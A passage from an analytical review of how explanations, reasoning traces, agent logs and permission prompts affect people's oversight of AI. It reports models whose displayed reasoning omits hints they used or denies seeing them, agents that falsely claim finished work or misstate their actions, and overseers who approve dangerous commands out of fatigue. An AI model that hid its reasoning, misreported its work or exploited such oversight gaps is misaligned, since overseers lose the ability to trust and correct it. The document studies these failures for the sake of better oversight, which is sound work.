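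"Accuracy" here means the probability that a student assigned to the correct diagnosis. Khanna and colleagues report in their abstract that explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when the AI was wrong. In their main results table, the gain is 6.3 points (from 87.4% to 93.7%) and the loss is 4.9 (from 14.3% to 9.4%). The table's figures fit the overall gain of about three points that they also report, whereas the abstract's figures would give about two.

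By both sets of figures, explanations made the students more accurate overall. The AI was right in nearly three out of four cases, so explanations reinforced good advice more often than bad. Based on the figures in the table, explanations would do net harm only if losing a point of accuracy on wrong advice mattered about three and a half times as much as gaining a point on right advice. It might matter that much in medicine, when wrong advice leads to a dangerous treatment.

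The results look more worrying when split by whether the student's first diagnosis was right. The figures below are the average probability students gave to the correct diagnosis.

| Student's first diagnosis | AI's advice | Before advice | After bare advice | After explained advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 85.6% | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 79.9% | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 8.4% | 74.6% | 88.4% |
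| Wrong | Wrong | 6.1% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

In the second row, the student had the right diagnosis and the AI had the wrong one, which is when an overseer is most valuable. Advice alone lowered the probability students gave to the correct diagnosis by 44 points, and adding an explanation lowered it by another 14. But in the third row, explanations helped students give up a wrong diagnosis for the right one.

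Khanna and colleagues write that students who were unsure to begin with suffered most from wrong advice that came with an explanation. But the figures they give for this in their introduction, a loss of 14.4 points and a gain of 13.8, are the differences in the second and third rows, which separate students by whether they were right at first, not by whether they were sure.

Some movement towards the AI is reasonable, since it was usually right. To work out how much, Khanna and colleagues use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If a student gives a diagnosis the probability p, and an AI with accuracy m then recommends it, her new probability should be

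pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − m)/4)

The division by four assumes that the AI's errors fall evenly on the other four diagnoses. Suppose a student gives 80% to the correct diagnosis and 5% to each of the others, and the AI recommends one of the others. With m at 73%, she should raise the AI's choice to about 36% and leave the correct diagnosis at about 54%. The students in the second row started at about 80% too, on average, and they ended well below 54% even without an explanation. (The calculation takes her first 80% at face value. If students tend to be overconfident, they should move further.)

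Khanna and colleagues also used the formula in reverse, to calculate how accurate a student must have taken the AI to be from her probabilities before and after the advice. Without explanations, students acted as if the AI were 84% accurate when it was right and 76% accurate when it was wrong. With explanations, these figures rose to 88% and 79%. So students could partly tell good advice from bad, and explanations made both kinds more convincing by similar amounts.

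Khanna and colleagues suggest showing explanations only when the AI's confidence is above a threshold, and calculate that this would be worth 25% to 40% more than always explaining. None of their students used such an interface. Bansal and colleagues' adaptive display had a similar aim but did not make people significantly more accurate.

### Screening proposals without an answer key

Both of those experiments used questions with known answers, but the 48 health proposals in the MIT Solve competition have no answer key. 228 screeners made 3,002 decisions about them with no AI, with a GPT-4 recommendation alone, or with a recommendation and a written rationale.

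The researchers judged the quality of these decisions by comparing them with the verdicts of four human experts, as described in Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*. "Better decisions" therefore means decisions closer to the experts' verdicts. A false positive was a proposal that the screener passed but the experts would have failed, and a false negative was the reverse.

*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that, in the newest version of the study, bare recommendations improved the screeners' decisions by this measure. Recommendations with a rationale did not, although screeners followed them more often. The extra compliance came mainly when GPT-4 advised rejection. Screeners who read its reasons for failing a proposal passed fewer weak entries but also rejected substantially more entries that the experts thought should advance. In signal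 detection terms, that looks like a stricter threshold for passing a proposal, with little or no gain in telling good proposals from bad.

An earlier version of *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reported that screeners did better with an AI recommendation, with or without a rationale, than with no AI help. The newest version no longer includes this claim for recommendations with a rationale. In both versions, adding a rationale to the recommendation brought no improvement, so that finding is the safer one. It is less certain whether the rationale also removed the benefit of the recommendation alone.

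Here too, the recommendation influenced screeners more than the rationale did. According to Okoone, screeners without AI reached the same verdict as GPT-4 in 54% of cases, while those who saw its recommendation did so in roughly 75%, with or without a rationale. But in an earlier version of the study, Lane and colleagues found that the rationale made screeners 12 percentage points more likely to follow the AI on matters of opinion. It made no significant difference when the AI failed a proposal on a matter of fact, which screeners could check in the application. Experts and community screeners responded similarly.

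Lane and colleagues also tracked mouse movements. When GPT-4 failed a proposal on factual grounds, screeners who clicked around more were more likely to override it, especially if they had a rationale to read. This might mean that a rationale about facts gives people something to check, and that checking leads to overrides. Or people who already disagreed may have looked for material to justify themselves. Lane and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

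Boussioux says in the Foster School of Business' *AI in the Driver's Seat?* that experts tended to look for evidence for or against the AI's suggestions and usually ended up agreeing with them. As a result, the AI did not make the screening any faster.

Agreement with the four experts is a reasonable benchmark, but it doesn't measure whether the chosen ventures will succeed. If GPT-4 and the experts both favour polished, conventional proposals, screeners who follow GPT-4 will score well whether or not they chose well. This could make the recommendations given without rationales look better than they are. The problem matters most for unusual proposals, and the 2025 version warned that rationales may lead screeners to reject promising ones.

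### Where explanations have helped

An explanation can improve decisions if it contains something the person needs and doesn't already have. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) offers a way to estimate this before running a full experiment. The method first measures how well people do without the explanation, then calculates how much a perfectly rational decision-maker could gain by adding the explanation to what people already contribute.

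The paper applied this method to Bansal and colleagues' review tasks and found that the possible gain was close to zero for nearly every kind of explanation. This makes sense because people reading a beer review can already see which words are positive. The one exception was highlights for the recommended answer on the book reviews, which is also the combination where Bansal and colleagues found that explanations helped people when the AI was wrong.

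In the same paper's reanalysis of a deception-detection experiment, all three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions. People are bad at this task. In the fake-review experiments that Bansal and colleagues reviewed, unaided participants did hardly better than chance. A display that highlights suspicious wording can teach people signs of deception they would have missed. But some of the improvement in such tasks may come from people agreeing more often with an AI that judges better than they do, so a higher score does not prove that they have become better at catching its errors.

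Explanations may also help with goals other than accuracy. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that people who saw explanations about fairness made fairer parole decisions. Bias is hard to spot in a single case, so the explanations may have given participants information they lacked. The experimenters simulated both the AI's recommendations and the explanations to control how biased each recommendation was. They acknowledge that this limits how far the result applies to real systems.

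The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to do better than either when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Including an explanation with the AI's output made no significant difference to the combination's performance.

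That result counts against any large general benefit from explanations. It is weaker evidence about a particular display, because the experiments with and without explanations also differed in their tasks, participants and AI quality. An average near zero is also expected if explanations often raise accuracy when the advice is right and lower it when the advice is wrong. In Khanna and colleagues' experiment, these two effects left a net gain of about three points because the AI was right 73% of the time. If the AI had been right 44% of the time and the effects had stayed the same size, there would have been no gain.

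## Displayed reasoning from language models

The medical students and the MIT Solve screeners read reasons attached to a finished recommendation. Many language models now also write a long reasoning trace before they answer, in which they restate the question, try an approach, check a result, and sometimes start again. Developers have models produce these traces mainly because doing so improves their answers to hard problems. An overseer might therefore expect a trace to be more candid than an argument written to support a conclusion.

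### What users see

When a product "shows its thinking", the text may be the raw reasoning trace, a summary of it, or a justification that a model wrote after the answer was produced. All three can read like someone thinking aloud, so a reader often can't tell which one she is reading.

Raw traces come mostly from open-weight models such as DeepSeek R1, which anyone can download and run. The programmer Armin Ronacher notes that these traces can be long and confusing. Users of the leading commercial models see a summary at most. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's developer guide for Claude, no setting returns the raw trace. A different model writes the summary, and with the newest models developers get one only if they ask for it. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning from developers. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a summary, which may be empty, and an encrypted record that users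 can't read.

Companies have reasons to show summaries instead of raw reasoning traces. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, point out that competitors could train their own models on raw traces, and that traces sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. But a biologist who reads "I checked that the sample labels match" may then be reading one model's description of another model's text, and neither text is a log of what the agent did to her files.

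Many people never read the reasoning. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* quotes Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google DeepMind, as saying that only a very small share of Gemini app users read it. Experiments that make people wait while the reasoning appears can therefore show the effects of reading it, but not how often it affects decisions in ordinary use.

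### Why the text may not describe what produced the answer

Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Davies and Bearman describe several ways a trace can be unfaithful. The model may determine the answer as soon as it has processed the question, then write steps that lead to it. Or it may need the extra computation that comes with writing more text to get the answer right, even though the text doesn't describe that computation. The model's choice of words could also encode information that ordinary readers wouldn't notice.

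In one common test, the experimenter asks a question, then asks it again with a hint added, such as a remark that an expert favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, and the experimenter checks whether the trace mentions the hint. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues ran tests of this kind in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They found that the rate at which models mentioned the hints they had used was often below 20%, a finding that *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) repeats in its review of such work. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which a model wrote that it saw no hints in the question while its answers showed that it was using them.

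In *Lie to Me* (2026), Young tested the displayed reasoning of 12 open-weight models and found faithfulness rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Davies and Bearman write that by October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all reported signs that their latest models' reasoning was becoming harder to monitor.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) criticizes the hint test, arguing that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This seems right, since a trace is much shorter than the computation behind it, and leaving something out is different from stating something false. But the omission can still matter a lot to an overseer. Suppose a language model reads an ECG and a referral letter that suggests atrial fibrillation. Its trace might list several true features of the ECG and never mention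 the letter. The doctor would then take the model's diagnosis as independent support for the letter, when the model might have just copied it from the letter.

An unfaithful trace can still be useful to an overseer who wants to check the answer and doesn't care how the model reached it. For example, the validity of a proof doesn't depend on how it was produced. Whether displayed reasoning helps people catch errors is therefore partly a separate question from whether it is faithful, and answering it requires experiments with people.

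### When the overseer knows something the AI doesn't

An overseer is especially valuable when she has information that the system lacks. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested the effect of displayed reasoning in that situation. Their 752 participants played hiring managers. Each candidate was rated from 1 to 5 on education, experience and personality fit, and a formula that weighted personality fit most heavily determined who should be hired. Participants could study ten past decisions to work out what mattered.

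In the first 20 rounds, participants and the AI both saw only education and experience. In the next 20, participants also saw a rating of personality fit, and the experimenters told them that the AI did not have it. In every round, participants recorded their own decision, saw the AI's recommendation, and then made a final decision. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision, initial or final, and never learned which ones were correct.

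A third of the participants saw only the recommendation, after a message that the AI was thinking. Another third also saw one paragraph of reasoning, and the rest saw a longer version with three lines of argument. "Agreement" below is the share of final decisions that matched the AI's recommendation.

| Reasoning shown | Agreement without the fit rating | Agreement with the fit rating | Accuracy gained from the fit rating |
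|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

Chen and colleagues measured reliance, though they describe the result as an increase in trust. Participants in all three groups sensibly relied on the AI less once they had information it lacked. Those who could read its reasoning reduced their reliance less and gained less from the extra information.

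Chen and colleagues set the weights so that the AI would be more accurate than people who lacked the fit rating and less accurate than people who had it. Greater agreement with the AI therefore probably helped in the first 20 rounds, when participants lacked the rating, and hurt in the next 20, when they had it.

Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, does not explain the result. Participants had already recorded their own answer, so the AI's was not the first they considered. The group without reasoning also saw the AI's recommendations, so any effect of the recommendation alone was present in all three groups. The experimenters had told participants that the AI lacked the rating, so ignorance of this does not explain the result either.

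One published example suggests what may have happened. The candidate had the lowest education rating and a middling one for experience. The AI recommended rejection because the company had previously turned down someone with the same experience and much better education. The argument is reasonable given those two ratings, but it leaves out the third, personality fit. A participant who could see that the fit was excellent had good reason to override the recommendation, even though she would have found no mistake in the text.

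The effect was fairly small. Four more agreements per hundred decisions is less than one extra agreement per person over 20 rounds, and participants who saw reasoning still kept more than 80% of the benefit of the extra rating. The last column may also overstate the harm. It subtracts first-half accuracy from second-half accuracy, so a better first half reduces the gain as much as a worse second half does. Chen and colleagues report that reasoning modestly improved first-half accuracy. But even if every extra agreement in that half had corrected a mistake, the improvement would explain only 1.3 of the 2 points lost with brief reasoning and 2 of the 3.2 lost with extensive reasoning.

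A more serious limitation is that participants did not read raw traces. Chen and colleagues started from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was too long to show. For the extensive version, they had a model rewrite it as three first-person reasons for the final decision, written "as if you are figuring things out in the moment". Their instructions for the brief version ruled out conclusions such as "difficult to decide". They had suggested beforehand that displayed reasoning might help people judge an AI because it contains self-checks and signs of uncertainty, but this editing probably removed most of them. The experiment is therefore better evidence about one-sided arguments that look like thinking than about raw traces. When Palod and colleagues showed people raw traces, discrimination may also have improved.

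Reasoning shortened to a paragraph produced about as much agreement as the extensive version, so much of the effect may come from seeing any plausible argument.

### Finding planted errors in six formats

Designers can also rearrange a model's reasoning to make it easier to follow. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six formats. They had GPT-5 solve arithmetic problems and logic puzzles and answer factual questions in each format, and kept only the problems it got right in all six. They then planted a single error, a wrong calculation or a false premise, in some of the texts.

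In the error-finding task, each of the 50 participants, recruited in university classes, saw one problem in all six formats. Some of the six texts contained an error. For each text, participants picked a step as faulty, reported no error, or said they couldn't tell. They also rated from 1 to 5 how far they would rely on reasoning in each format, and at the end chose a favourite format.

| Format | Favourite of | Planted errors located | False alarms on correct texts | Reliance rating |
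|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% | 3.32 |
| Plain step-by-step text | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% | 4.04 |
| Majority answer from five attempts | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% | 3.37 |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% | 3.88 |
| Series of subproblems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% | 3.52 |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% | 3.54 |

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer plans and subproblems but check plain text better. Their evidence for the preference is weaker than their evidence for the difference in checking. Thirteen people chose plans as their overall favourite, 11 chose subproblems and 11 chose plain text. Across eight more specific questions, such as which format made errors easiest to detect, participants chose plain text slightly more often than either plans or subproblems. But on one of those questions, about confidence in making a decision,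 31 of the 50 participants chose plans or subproblems and only four chose plain text.

This confidence seems misplaced for plans. Participants located a little over half of the errors in plans and nearly all of those in plain text. They also raised more false alarms about correct plans, so the missed errors were not due to participants becoming more accepting. Counting a correctly located error as a hit gives a d' of about 3.1 for plain text and about 1 for plans, so the plans apparently made it harder to tell sound reasoning from flawed reasoning.

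With subproblems, by contrast, participants located 90.5% of the errors, nearly as many as with plain text, but they wrongly suspected about one in five correct texts. Subproblems may still be a good format if missed errors are much more harmful than wasted checks.

Participants also said they would rely most on plain text, the format in which they found errors best, so stated trust and accuracy can rise together. It is less clear why plain text worked so well. Headings and plans may draw attention to how a solution is organised and away from whether each step is correct. But participants had trouble seeing which steps mattered in all of the formats. When asked which step led most directly to the answer, they agreed only modestly, with scores from 0.11 to 0.37 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

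Each participant judged each format once in this task, so each percentage in the table is based on only about 25 judgments. The false-alarm rates for plain text and plans correspond to 2 in 26 and 5 in 26, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference in locating errors is probably real, at least for these problems, but the comparison is not quite even because only subproblems and templates had errors planted in the factual questions. Participants could also compare six versions of the same solution, which an overseer can rarely do.

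*LLM4Trust* (2026) reports a much more favourable result. Twenty volunteers answered 12 questions about how trustworthy something was, with and without step-by-step explanations from a language model. With the explanations, their accuracy rose by 29% and their confidence by 25%. If the model was usually right, they may have become more accurate just by agreeing with it more often, so the result is weak evidence that they would catch its mistakes.

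### Missing steps and a confident tone

Lim and colleagues planted errors that a reader could point to. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, also tested omissions, which a reader cannot point to in the text. Each of their 800 participants saw one picture with a short description of a situation, a model's verdict on whether it was morally acceptable, and the reasoning for that verdict. The reasoning was either sound or altered by the experimenters, who removed an important step, added a contradiction, or inserted a detail that was not in the picture or description.

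Participants first said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. Then, on a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how much they agreed with the verdict and how willing they would be to trust the system with similar judgments. The d' values below are calculated from the proportions of participants who reported an error.

| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
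| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 | – |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 | 0.75 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 | 1.51 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 | 1.44 |

Missing steps were by far the hardest flaw to notice, which fits the hiring experiment, where nothing in the text reminded participants of the rating it left out. They were also the most common flaw when Park and colleagues examined reasoning from six current models. Some of the gaps may have been harmless, however. People often leave obvious steps out of their own arguments, and Park and colleagues accept that some participants may have filled in a missing step without regarding it as an error.

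Park and colleagues argue that people trust reasoning when they agree with its verdict, whether or not the reasoning is flawed. Agreement and trust were closely correlated (0.82), and people who reported an error tended to give lower ratings for both. But a careful reader who had just found a mistake would also trust the reasoning less. Participants who noticed a planted flaw gave an average trust rating of 1.99, while those who missed it gave 3.12, close to the 3.23 for sound reasoning. This suggests that participants lowered their trust when they noticed a problem but often didn't notice. People who disliked a verdict may also have looked harder for flaws in the reasoning, which seems quite likely for moral questions, where there is no agreed answer to check against.

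The AI models that Park and colleagues tested as checkers also struggled with missing steps. When asked a general question about errors, a model detected 31% of them. With a list of error types to look for, it detected 79%, and it raised false alarms about 20% of sound reasoning in both cases. When told to look specifically for missing steps, it detected 90% but raised false alarms about half of the sound reasoning. The list therefore made the model better at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning, while the narrower instruction made it more likely to report a problem whether or not there was one. Park and colleagues did not test such a list with people.

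Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the reasoning, which was hedged (with words such as "might" and "perhaps"), neutral, or confident (with words such as "definitely" and "obvious"). Participants reported an error in 50.4% of cases with the hedged version, 47.0% with the neutral one and 40.5% with the confident one. They conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny.

These percentages appear to cover both sound and flawed reasoning, since they average about 46%, whereas participants reported errors in about 58% of the flawed cases alone. A confident tone may therefore have reduced false alarms as well as correct detections, as it would if it only made people more reluctant to report errors. But Park and colleagues say the effect was largest for missing steps, so the tone probably did cause participants to miss some real flaws.

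Tone had almost no effect on stated trust, which averaged 2.56 with hedged wording and 2.70 with either neutral or confident wording, even though people reported fewer errors when the wording was confident.

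## Action logs, plans and approval requests from AI agents

Most of the reasoning that people checked in those experiments was short and supported a single answer. An AI agent, however, may visit several websites, edit files and run code before it reports back. An overseer checking the log of these actions for a mistake first has to work out where it might be.

The operator often reviews an agent's work only after it is finished, as when a biologist audits it. Passi and Singh also describe monitoring and steering an agent in real time, but much of an agent's appeal is that its user can do something else while it works.

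Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent's user is usually also its overseer. She wants the task finished, but she also has to judge whether each step is accurate and safe. The agent writes part of the record she uses to judge this, and the record can be wrong. In one case, a person ordering food through an agent read in its log that it had put three items in the online cart and believed it, although the cart held only two.

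### Errors in long logs

The food order comes from the first of three Microsoft Research studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026). Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a system whose agent works in a web browser while the user sees its plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

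Participants in the first study ran several tasks at once. One was to calculate how much a family would save over four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of day tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three found the right answer. The agent also usually assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Two participants noticed this, one because the system asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the time.

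These errors resemble the missing steps in Park and colleagues' experiment, because an estimated price looks much like one the agent has looked up. But some participants saw a problem and carried on. One remarked that the agent was not on the official website, which "kinda defeats the point", but decided to trust it. Another noticed that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and thought five was probably enough. The second case is hard to call overreliance, because the participant knew what was missing and didn't mind.

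In the second study, 12 people, eight of them from the first, judged work the agent had already finished. The researchers summarised each log in one of three ways. A flowchart showed the agent's steps. A "citation" summary gave a short justification of the answer with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed the requirements for a correct answer and the agent's assumptions. The full log was always available.

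Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with citations and 65% with the specification. They also judged every right answer correctly with the specification, so it did not simply make them more suspicious of all answers. But they took about 525 seconds per task with the specification, compared with 390 for the other two. The comparison is unreliable because each design had its own three tasks, and the flowchart may have had the hardest ones.

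Half of the participants accepted a wrong answer on at least one task and explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that the agent's steps seemed logical, "so I would believe it is correct". A sensible plan is some evidence of a good result, but it can't show whether the agent carried out each step properly. An agent that sets out to compare the reviews of six hiking trails has a good plan even if it misreads the sixth. Lim and colleagues' participants also missed more errors in solutions that began with a plan.

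### Check marks that repeated the agent's claims

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the full log. The new interface listed the requirements for a correct answer. If someone had asked for the price of a train ticket on a Friday, for example, one requirement would be that the agent had searched for Friday trains. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. A list of assumptions appeared below the requirements. Clicking on an item took the user to the relevant part of the log, with the important words and images highlighted.

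The researchers added the marks by hand, based on the agent's own account. If the log wrongly stated that the agent had met a requirement, the requirement got a green check mark. A check mark meant only that the agent had reported success, but a user could easily think someone had verified the result. Such false reports are probably common in practice. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 41% said they often saw an agent claim to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken.

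Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the old interface and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely. The counts below are calculated from the published averages, and confidence is rated from 1 to 7.

| | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments, out of 48 | 35 (72.9%) | 37 (77.1%) |
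| Wrong answers caught, out of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after catching a wrong answer | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

Participants caught the same number of errors with each interface. The small gain in accuracy came from two right answers that people had rejected with the old interface. The effect on accuracy is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.52 to 0.94 standard deviations, or from a moderate loss to a large gain.

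The change in confidence is more worrying. With the old interface, people who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less sure than people who accepted a right one, but with the new interface they were about equally sure. A team that had a second reviewer check the answers it accepted with the least confidence would probably have caught some of the errors with the old interface. With the new one, confidence would have been little help in finding them.

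This finding is based on only 11 missed errors per interface. The interval for the rise in confidence after a missed error runs from 0.01 to 1.88 standard deviations, which barely excludes zero. The interval is probably too narrow, because the same 12 people made all the judgments and only four different answers were wrong. The time saved in catching errors is also not clearly different from zero.

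The study's twelve participants are enough to show that this failure can happen and to suggest why, but too few to show how often it happens or to rule out a useful improvement in accuracy. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the check marks caused the extra confidence, but they did not test them separately from the highlights, links and list of assumptions that the new interface also added. They also note that many participants did the task themselves in the browser, which may have hidden differences between the interfaces. Several participants said they wouldn't go to that much trouble in everyday life, so people may ordinarily miss more errors than they did in the study.

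### Silent defects and confident programmers

An accurate check mark can also mislead users if it covers less than they think. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Looks Fine to Me* with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each participant completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent, which wrote a function for them. Automated checks then tested the code.

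The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others it had a visible defect, which made the checks fail and came with a comment explaining the problem. In the last two it had a silent defect, which broke one of the requirements but did not make the checks fail. Participants could hand in the code only after it passed the checks, but the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, test it with their own inputs, or question the agent.

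Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result. For 34 of the 43 they missed (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were only slightly more confident when they had fixed the defect.

Dissanayake and colleagues separate three things that people often call oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully participants think they checked the work. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did to check it, such as reading the code or running a test. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the defect.

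The three often came apart. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the required automated checks, so very few of the misses came from people who did nothing. But in 23 cases this checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40 cases they examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that could reveal the defect. They recognised it in 30 cases and fixed it in 26. (Participants fixed the other two defects by less targeted means.)

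In one task, the agent wrote code to add up a member's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither the supplied example nor a test with a cancelled charge would reveal this. A test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. To choose that test, a programmer had to think about how the code might fail, and better programmers did this more successfully. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

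Participants' sense of how thorough they had been was a better guide than their confidence to whether they had caught a silent defect. They rated their thoroughness 4.14 out of 5 on average when they caught one and 3.49 when they missed one. They also spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught it, compared with 5.8 on the others. These figures probably overstate how much effort helps, because fixing a defect takes time and finding one gives a person good reason to feel thorough.

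Dissanayake and colleagues also examined whether a visible failure makes people more vigilant. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible one, but one of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. The researchers suggest that a visible failure prompts closer checking, but that the effect may wear off after a single success.

That explanation doesn't fit the numbers well. Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round of three tasks. If their vigilance had just worn off, detection should have returned to about that level instead of falling to 9%. A success after a failure might reassure people so much that they check less than they did at first, but chance seems at least as likely an explanation. Only six people had a correct task between the failure and the defect, and the defects varied greatly in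 difficulty, with detection ranging from 8% on one task to 75% on another. The difference was still significant after adjusting for difficulty, but Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

A larger improvement came between the two rounds. After the first three tasks, participants learned how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They did extra checks about as often as before, but more of those checks led them to recognise the defect. They may have learned to test code better, or may have realised, as one participant said afterwards, that the experiment contained traps.

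### Approval requests and approval rates

Reviewing an agent's finished work can't prevent damage it has already done, such as wiping a database, so many coding agents ask for permission before they take certain actions. Until August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code asked all users by default before it ran commands or changed files.

Users accept nearly all of Claude Code's approval requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an acceptance rate of 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97%. Anthropic attributes much of this to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

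A high approval rate is weak evidence of fatigue, because most requests are probably harmless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and the user ought to refuse 30 of them. A user who refuses exactly those 30 and a user who refuses 30 at random both have an approval rate of 97%, but the second catches only about one of the dangerous requests on average. The rate also excludes requests that users have switched off, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

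Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that many users read the plans. The lower rate for permission requests doesn't show that users neglect them, because users have more reasons to reject a plan. They may prefer another approach, and changing course takes little effort before the work has started.

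Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic paid 1,053 testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. At some point in each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, an automated check that reviews commands in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only six that auto mode had allowed.

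This is much stronger evidence of careless approval than the 97% figure, although Anthropic ran the experiment to support a change to its own product. The testers worked in a test environment, where a deleted file would not have hurt them, and people may read more carefully when their own work is at risk. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline over a session comes from comparing different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers or auto mode refused harmless commands. Without that figure, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from better discrimination rather than a stricter threshold.

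In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans. Users now see an approval request mainly when the check has blocked something and the agent can't find another way to proceed. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour, but notes that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

### Why people approve without looking

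Some permission requests don't give people enough information to judge what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of problems with agents and files, found 31 involving uninformative requests, which showed the command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. Even a well-rested expert could not make a good decision from that line alone. In 80 reports, users had turned on automatic approval, which the study attributes to the burden of answering hundreds of requests per session. Some of these reports also involved uninformative requests.

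*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than growing trust. An agent that treated past approvals as a lasting preference could therefore give itself permissions that its user never meant to grant.

People who carefully check the code an agent writes don't necessarily check its actions. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two kinds of review catch different problems, since an agent can read a password or delete data without leaving any trace in the code it delivers. Only 20% of the developers said they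 logged or audited their agents' actions.

Developers who knew about the risks did not seem to review agents' requests more closely. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more requests. However, the developers were reporting their own habits, and those who know more about security may be more willing to admit to lapses.

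Developers who inspected diffs, which show the lines of code that have changed, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to sensitive files. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff may give developers something concrete to check. Another possible explanation is that cautious developers are more likely both to inspect diffs and to refuse risky requests.

### Oversight that wears out the overseer

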